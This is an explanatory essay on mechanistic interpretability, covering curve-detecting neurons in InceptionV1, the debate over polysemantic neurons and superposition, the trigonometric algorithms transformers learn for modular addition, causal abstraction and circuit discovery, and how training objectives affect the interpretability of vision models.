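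The researchers began with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make one neuron's activation as high as possible. For the curve neurons, this always produced images of curves, even when the researchers also optimised for variety among the images. They took this as evidence that curves cause these neurons to activate, because the procedure changes the image and the activation changes as a result. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most, so it could miss other features that activate the neuron more weakly.

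The researchers used ordinary photographs for this and focused on 3b:379, which is active in about 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that excite it most contain clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to get that neuron's contribution to the sum. Pictures of these contributions showed the curves in the photographs.

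Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. The strongest activations came from curves, but weak activations were far more common and came from a mixture of things. The group therefore multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, as a rough measure of how much that level matters to the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. They had some reason to, because Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages, and the contribution pictures revealed faint curves that he had missed. Still, 55% is modest, and "curve detector" probably describes the neuron's strong activations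 better than its weak ones.

The most convincing tests used drawings, which let a researcher change a curve's orientation, curvature or colour and keep everything else fixed. Such a change is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Some drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses than curves, and each step in rounding off an angle's corner strengthened the response. The group also rotated photographs of curves, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose.

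The same experiments left some questions open. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond more strongly to curves with short lines sticking out of them, like the marks around a clock face, and the group had several guesses about why but didn't favour any of them. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover, and neurons that respond to two orientations at once fill these gaps only partly.

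*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined those gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. For layer 3b, it had eight times as many units as the layer has neurons. Some of these units detect curves at the missing orientations, which no single neuron had been found to detect. The ten neurons are therefore only part of how layer 3b represents curves.

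Even so, the results count against Boge's claim about hidden parameters, because the label "a curve at this orientation" correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input.

### How the weights turn edges into curves

Once we know what a neuron responds to, we still need to explain how it does so. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by reading the weights. For each neuron, they displayed the weights from the previous layer as a grid of pictures, gave the neuron a label, and grouped it with similar neurons into a family. They repeated this through the first five layers and traced the connections between families back to the pixels. Rabiza describes this procedure in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* and treats the result as a mechanistic explanation of the kind biologists give.

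The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, and then into cleaner line detectors and early detectors for small curves. Layer 3a has proper curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The curve detectors in 3b, which take their input from 3a, do not.

A made-up neuron shows how weights can do this. Three line detectors cover a patch: the left one detects a rising line, the middle one a flat line and the right one a falling line. Each outputs 1 if its line is present and 0 otherwise. A curve neuron takes all three as inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. An arch sets off all three detectors, so the neuron's activation is 3 − 1 = 2. A pointed roof sets off only the left and right detectors and gives 1. A flat line gives 0. Real curve neurons have many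 more inputs, and a curve facing the wrong way pushes their sums well below zero, but their activations rank these shapes in the same order.

The group then tested its account by setting the weights of a new network by hand, without any training, following the steps it had described. On drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, the new network's curve neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did. This is a demanding test because a vague description of lines and curves would not have been enough to set the weights. It shows that the described method is enough to detect curves, while the evidence that InceptionV1 uses that method comes from InceptionV1's own weights.

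This work covered ten curve neurons, which are about 2% of the 480 neurons in layer 3b and less than 0.2% of all the neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers expected it to take a week, but it took months. They also sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, but studied most of them far less closely. In their experience, a family's main function is usually clear at a glance, but working out the details takes months.

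Those layers are also the easiest to understand, because they are close to the pixels. Explaining why InceptionV1 classifies a photograph as a fox requires understanding the later layers too, where there were isolated successes. For example, when the group removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. This links one component to the final classification, which the work on curves mostly did not attempt to do.

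### Neurons that made no sense

Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looked like a detector for upward curves that also responded, for no apparent reason, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Its responses had seemed irregular only because the first description of the neuron was wrong.

Other neurons were harder to explain. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to polysemantic neurons. The most famous, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons undermine the method that worked for curves, because a large weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron could be due to cats or to cars, and the weight alone does not show which. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge and hoped to "unfold" them into simpler parts or to train networks without them.

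The group also found a circuit in which a car detector's signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, into neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a network with too few neurons can store "car" as an unusual combination of dog neurons and recover it in a later layer. This causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Researchers could read almost nothing in the last layer before the output. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), says that people at the time thought 5% of neurons were readable.

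Superposition was a discouraging explanation. A network could pack unrelated features together in many ways that work about equally well, so researchers would learn almost nothing from finding two in the same neuron. They would have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features, and then study that model instead of the network.

### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew much of this, including his own reading of the two famous examples. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

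He now reads 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. Leiphone reports that a fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round things like wheels and balls suppress it. The old pictures had misled the researchers. Feature visualisation changes an image in whatever way raises the activation, and because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs, adding whiskers or fur often helped. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what pushes the neuron below zero.

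This is plausible and resembles what happened with the cups and pans, but a loose enough description will cover almost any two objects. Drawings can test this one, as they did for curves. If it is right, a plain V with no cat or car in it should excite 4e:55, and rounding off the V's point should weaken the effect.

According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons in the other example respond to things that are symmetrical and face the camera, whether dogs or cars. The team used AI agents to trace the signal through the network and cut connections one at a time, and found that the signal continues into both the car and the dog classifications. Superposition required some part of the network to use the combination of dog neurons to recover a hidden car, and Cammarata says no part does. He knows of no published second example.

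Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The group had once found almost no readable neurons in the last layer, but he now rates 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easy to interpret. He thinks the old design made the later layers "overflow" and that weak tools then made the problem look worse than it was.

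He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata's improved network learned from the same labelled photographs as the original InceptionV1 and was no smaller. If its last layer still became readable, then neither the labels nor the size had made the original unreadable. People blamed deep learning in general for opacity that came partly from one 2014 design and from the tools they used to examine it. So architecture is a plausible cause of any difference in readability between the original InceptionV1 and a newer network trained without labels, such as a foundation model.

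It is harder to say how much of the change came from the architecture rather than the tools. Leiphone reports that better tools made even the original network much more readable. But when Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so the tools cannot explain the whole change.

The result on size suggests that making image classifiers of this kind larger does not make their neurons less readable. But larger networks also have more neurons, so Søgaard's argument from size still applies. Even if every neuron in a network were readable, the computation leading to its answer could be too long for anyone to follow.

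### Growth and crowding

If neurons don't pack unrelated things together, something else must make some of them look as though they do. Cammarata attributes this to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training like a tree. In Leiphone's example, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs photographed in rapeseed fields, and eventually to broccoli. The neuron would seem incoherent to anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least readable neurons as they developed, and found that they spread in this way. The history of training therefore explains how these neurons came to respond to such different things, which the finished parameters do not.

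He also tried to induce superposition. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, removing neurons should cause this. According to Leiphone, he cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass the layer, so later layers received only what passed through those ten neurons. Each of the ten was still interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the original network's ten separate curve detectors, and two others responded to circles.

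This is a good test because superposition implies a clear prediction, which failed. A defender could reply that ten neurons leave too little room for packing to work, so detail had to be lost. Measuring accuracy after each of a series of milder cuts would show whether that is right.

### Disputes over the revision

Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He has put the retrained network online, where others can examine its neurons. He and his employer, Goodfire, also have a stake in the answer. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

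*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that several researchers were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. His objection is about language models. The essay extends its claim to them, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that extension. None of the three researchers challenged the V-shaped reading of 4e:55 or the figures for the retrained image network.

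*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, which predates the essay, is the published work most directly relevant to the vision results. Besides the extra curve detectors, it reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into more specific parts, and that some neurons that make no sense alone help to represent features that do. Cammarata's team found nearly the reverse. According to Leiphone, their autoencoder's features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons did, which suggested that the features were artifacts of the autoencoder. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. A researcher could test this by drawing a curve at one of the orientations that no single neuron covers, removing the corresponding combination from layer 3b, and checking whether the later layers still respond to the curve.

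## A small transformer trained to add numbers

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer that, like InceptionV1, learned from labels. GPT-3 and other language models are also transformers, whereas InceptionV1 has a different architecture. The dimensions of the paper's transformer imply about 227,000 parameters, roughly a thirtieth as many as InceptionV1 has.

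The network adds numbers modulo 113. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the label is 37. Every pair has one correct label, so the network is a classifier with 113 classes.

Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then move information between the tokens' positions. Each head computes a weight for each token and adds up information from the tokens in those proportions. The result goes through a layer of 512 neurons, and a final set of weights produces a logit for each possible answer. This network has one such block of attention and neurons, while large language models stack many.

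The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each training step.

### Addition as rotation

On a clock, three hours after ten is one, because the hours go round in a circle. The trained network also places numbers on circles. It gives the number a the angle wa, where

w = 2πk / 113

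The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 values. A cosine and a sine give the position of a point on a circle, so the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).

To add the numbers, the network has to add their angles. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
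sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. The last step compares the sum with each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and this step needs only a weighted sum. The result is 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, with a positive coefficient αₖ for each:

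logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The same method works modulo 7, where the numbers are easier to follow. Let a be 5 and b be 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities then give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

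These are the cosine and sine of 2w, as they should be. The scores for each answer, with both coefficients set to 1, are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its lead is only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency works much less well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out.

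### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The researchers found this algorithm by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding used only six significantly, and later parts of the network used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

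These patterns are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas left accuracy unchanged.

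This is stronger evidence than most explanations of networks have. The five frequencies are necessary, and almost nothing else is. But the account is approximate, because 79 neurons do not closely fit a single-frequency formula. The ablations of the logits also do not show how the network computes the products.

### How the algorithm formed

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

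To find out what had changed, the group took copies of the network from throughout training and measured how well each performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on the training data without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. It then relied on them more and more until about pass 9,400, though its performance on new pairs barely improved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and performance on new pairs improved suddenly. The algorithm had therefore formed well before the test results could reveal it.

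The researchers also found that grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and did not happen without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, the delay before generalising disappeared. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that changing the architecture to remove some of the freedom that lets a network memorise made it generalise sooner.

These experiments explain why training replaced memorised answers with a general method, so the network is not entirely training-opaque. They do not explain why the network came to use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A network trained in the same way from a different random seed used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Søgaard's point that the finished parameters do not reveal their history applies to these frequencies.

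### Are small networks always transparent?

Søgaard hypothesized that no small model is inference-opaque. The adding network seems to refute this if it counts as small, because nobody could see trigonometry in its weights just by looking at them, and experts had to do a lot of work by hand to find it. Søgaard could reply that the network isn't small, since it has 227,000 parameters and he considers even 50,000 far too many for a person to grasp.

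The Alignment Research Center (ARC) provides a better test with *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. ARC fully explained a network with 10 parameters, including why it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, and more or less explained one with 32. Despite substantial effort, it did not manage to explain one with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, which is right 95.3% of the time.

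They did find roles for five of the 16 neurons. One, for example, roughly stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have denser connections and were harder to interpret. People who took up ARC's challenge online soon described more of the network, though not to ARC's standard.

That standard requires an explanation to let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. Søgaard asks only that experts can say why, in general, the network gives the output it does. But specialists could not say this about most of the 432-parameter network even after long study, let alone on inspection. Defending the hypothesis would mean calling a 432-parameter network large, and we would then learn very little about deep networks from it.

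The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The adding network has over 500 times as many parameters as ARC's, yet researchers can explain it much better. Its neurons fall into groups that each handle one frequency, while most of the neurons in ARC's network depend on many others. A naive Bayes classifier with 432 parameters would be tedious to read, but a person could consider each parameter separately. This supports the suspicion that non-linearity matters in combination with other properties.

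Difficulty also depends on what the experts know. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because the Fourier transform being used was suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the analysis showed that the networks use only a few frequencies, as the addition network does. Their parameters had not changed, so they had been opaque only to people who lacked the right description, as Humphreys's definition allows.

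### The clock and the pizza

Researchers named the trigonometric method the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to weight every token equally. Transformers with fixed attention cannot use it to multiply.

According to Zhong and colleagues, these networks learned a different method, which they named the Pizza. It also puts a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

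½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends on the sum, so all pairs with the same answer lie along the same line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The network's neurons can find the slice using absolute values, without multiplying a by b. The distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b, which gives the logits an extra factor:

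Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example modulo 7, at frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 5 and 2, because those two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Other frequencies can make up for this.

The formulas therefore make different predictions. The correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in a network with fixed attention, but not in one with ordinary attention. When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. When they varied attention gradually between fixed and ordinary, they found a sharp switch from one method to the other, though some networks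 seemed to use both. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes how different the two methods are and treats both as versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows a number to be identified from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer is in every active neuron's set. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which the paper confirms in both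 kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took two trained networks that Zhong's group had published, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to the neurons that handle a given frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the disc of midpoints that is supposed to be typical of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

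If they are right, the angles combine in the neurons and not in attention, and part of the 2023 explanation needs correcting. The evidence that the network relies on a few frequencies still holds. Nanda and colleagues tested that claim by removing frequencies, but this test could not distinguish between ways of combining the angles. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are "one algorithm" depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Predicting which pairs will get a weak score still requires the factor that depends on a − b, which the general procedure does not specify.

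### Many explanations for one network

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The explanation passes if intervening on a variable changes the algorithm's output in the same way that the corresponding intervention on the activations changes the network's output.

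Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition modulo 7 first computes a variable S, the remainder when a + b is divided by 7, and then outputs it. For inputs 5 and 4, S is 2; for inputs 1 and 3, it is 4. The researcher runs the network on 5 and 4, but copies in the activations that supposedly represent S from the run on 1 and 3. According to the algorithm, the output should be 4. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

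Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed the function perfectly.

They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or". An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be implemented. Both algorithms fitted the network. There were 159 ways to map them onto it, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

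"Exclusive or" shows how explanations can conflict. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two methods always give the same output but have different intermediate steps, so at most one should describe what a particular neuron does.

The 85 circuits are less worrying than they sound. Some may differ only by a connection that has no effect. More importantly, running a circuit alone shows that it could perform the task, not that the complete network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to give a causal justification for whatever they leave out of a circuit, which should rule out many of the 85. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

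The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a test by intervention. One response is to accept several explanations if they all predict behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable for predicting the network's output, but not enough for editing the network, which requires knowing which neurons to change.

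### Which mappings should count

A match between a network and an algorithm can come from the mapping rather than the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, if a layer's activations differ for every input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them and then compute whatever variable the algorithm requires. Such a match would reveal almost nothing about the network. Probes have a similar weakness.

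The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which a variable corresponds to a direction in activation space. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Researchers who restrict the mapping are assuming something about how networks store information. Without that assumption, they have no principled way to decide how complex a mapping they should allow to get a better match.

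The assumption can be tested, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews possible exceptions. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences used clearly non-linear representations. One group found a non-linear representation of the board in a transformer trained on games of Othello, though later work disputes that it has to be non-linear. When the paper was published, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Linear mappings are therefore a sensible default, but failing to find a linear match does not show that the network lacks the variable.

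The adding network suggests that a better restriction is to allow only mappings that the network's own later layers could compute. The directions that carry cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) meet this condition, because Nanda and colleagues took them from the network's output weights. A researcher could also try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If that network matched the algorithm equally well, the match would come from the mapping rather than from anything the trained network had learned.

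### The cost of finding a circuit

Even with agreed criteria, someone has to find the circuit. The "exclusive or" network has 18 connections between its neurons, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep, and a computer can check them all. With 100 connections there would be more than 10³⁰ ways, too many to check.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, examines whether circuits can be found efficiently, without checking every combination. For many versions of the problem, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, it proves that no efficient method works for every network, given standard assumptions in computer science. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough, though some more modest ones are easier.

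These results are about the worst case. A trained network may have regularities that make its circuits easier to find, and Nanda and colleagues found theirs by noticing a pattern, without searching through combinations. Researchers also use shortcuts, such as the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations searched and the square of the network's width. Doubling both would multiply the computation by about 16, which is feasible, unlike checking every combination. The method finds circuits without relying on interventions, so researchers would still need interventions to test them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits with provable guarantees.

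### The effects of size, tasks and labels

Larger networks take more computation to search and have more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Sutter's result differs in that it concerns what counts as a match and does not require a large network.

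Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, and the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, with no clear change after that. This is mildly encouraging for foundation models, since a network that performs many tasks with the same neurons may have fewer competing explanations for each task. But they tried at most six gates, which is too few to show whether this would outweigh the effect of size.

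None of these limits depends on labels. Most of these experiments used networks trained on labels, but the proofs and searches concern the finished network, whatever its training targets were. Some evidence also suggests that a different objective can lead to the same algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that learned modular addition by turning noise into pictures of numbers instead of choosing from a list of classes. This network also showed grokking and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. The detailed analysis covers only the simplest version, in which each number has a single picture, so the task was still close to predicting a label.

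## Image networks trained with labels, with captions and with neither

Image networks offer the closest thing to a controlled test of how the training objective affects explainability, because researchers have trained networks of similar design with labels, with captions and with images alone. In the most careful comparison so far, people understood the features of networks trained with labels somewhat better. But the networks also differed in their training data, so the labels may not be the reason.

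### Three ways to train on images

A label classifier such as InceptionV1 learns to give a high probability to the class that people chose for each photograph.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images on the internet paired with text. It consists of an image network and a text network, and training makes their outputs similar when an image and a caption belong together. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and computes a similarity score sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. The loss for image i is

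ℓᵢ = −log (exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ))

Suppose a batch has three image-caption pairs, and a photograph of a beagle scores 4 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with the other two. The right caption gets a probability of 0.94, and the loss is about 0.07. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the captions in the batch as the classes. A second term does the same for each caption, with the images as the classes. SigLIP, a later model from Google, instead classifies each possible pair separately as matching or not.

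DINO and its successors, from Meta, use no text. The training program crops and alters a photograph in different ways, and the network learns to give the different versions the same output. One copy of the network (the "student") learns to predict the output of another (the "teacher"), whose parameters are a running average of the student's:

ℓ = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

Here tₖ and pₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category k. Nobody has named these categories, so DINO fits Boge's argument about networks trained without labels much better than a language model does. To get named categories from a DINO model, researchers usually freeze it and use labelled images to train a small classifier on its activations.

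### Scoring neurons against a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared networks by counting the neurons that match concepts people already have. They assembled images with pixel-level or whole-image labels for concepts such as lamps, legs, kitchens, wood and stripes, and tested each neuron against 1,197 of these concepts.

For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the regions labelled as a given concept:

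score = area in both / area in either

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a low bar. If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 4,000 and the overlap is 250, the score is 250/4,750, or about 0.05. The neuron counts as a lamp detector even though three-quarters of its area contains no lamp. Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds did not change the networks' ranking. They also asked people to check the labels for neurons known to be interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

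They also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space do. They applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of a network, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, so two networks can give identical answers even though one is much easier to interpret.

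To compare training objectives, the researchers used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and close variants of it. Some were trained on labelled objects or scenes, and ten others on tasks that need no labels, such as colouring in grey photographs, reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. The network trained on labelled scenes had detectors for the most concepts. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

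The particular task mattered too. The colouring network never received colour as an input and developed almost no colour detectors. The sound network had detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires.

The list of concepts favours networks trained with labels. It contains what annotators had already thought worth labelling, including 468 kinds of scene, and the winning network had learned to classify scenes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but the list lacks. The count therefore shows that training on human categories produces more neurons that match human categories, but not that it makes networks easier to explain.

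The number of detectors also depended on the network's architecture. Among networks trained with labels, deeper architectures had more detectors than AlexNet. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and making some changes to the layers after it also produced many more detectors, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Asking people instead

A fixed list is unnecessary if people can show that they understand a neuron without naming it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

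The study covered nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) to one with 89 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and similar units, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and models trained on more data were no easier to interpret, and no newer model improved on InceptionV1. The researchers found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including the label-trained and CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and of a vision transformer. But in the CLIP versions, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the label-trained versions.

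A score of 80% overstates how well people understood these neurons, because the two test images came from the extremes of each neuron's activations. When the researchers made the test slightly harder for two of the models by choosing images from the 99th percentile, people's performance dropped sharply. As with InceptionV1's curve neurons, the strongest activations are the easiest to explain.

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced them with a program that measures how similar two images look to people (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024). It gives a high score when the strongly activating test image resembles the strongly activating examples more than the other test image does. Its average scores for the nine models had a 0.98 correlation with the human ones. The researchers also used it to pick out neurons that people had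 not yet seen, and people found the ones it rated easy much easier than the ones it rated hard.

They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower. The same happened within a single network during training, where the score jumped during the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers guess that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones. Every model in the survey had at least some training on ImageNet's labels, so it is little help in judging their effect.

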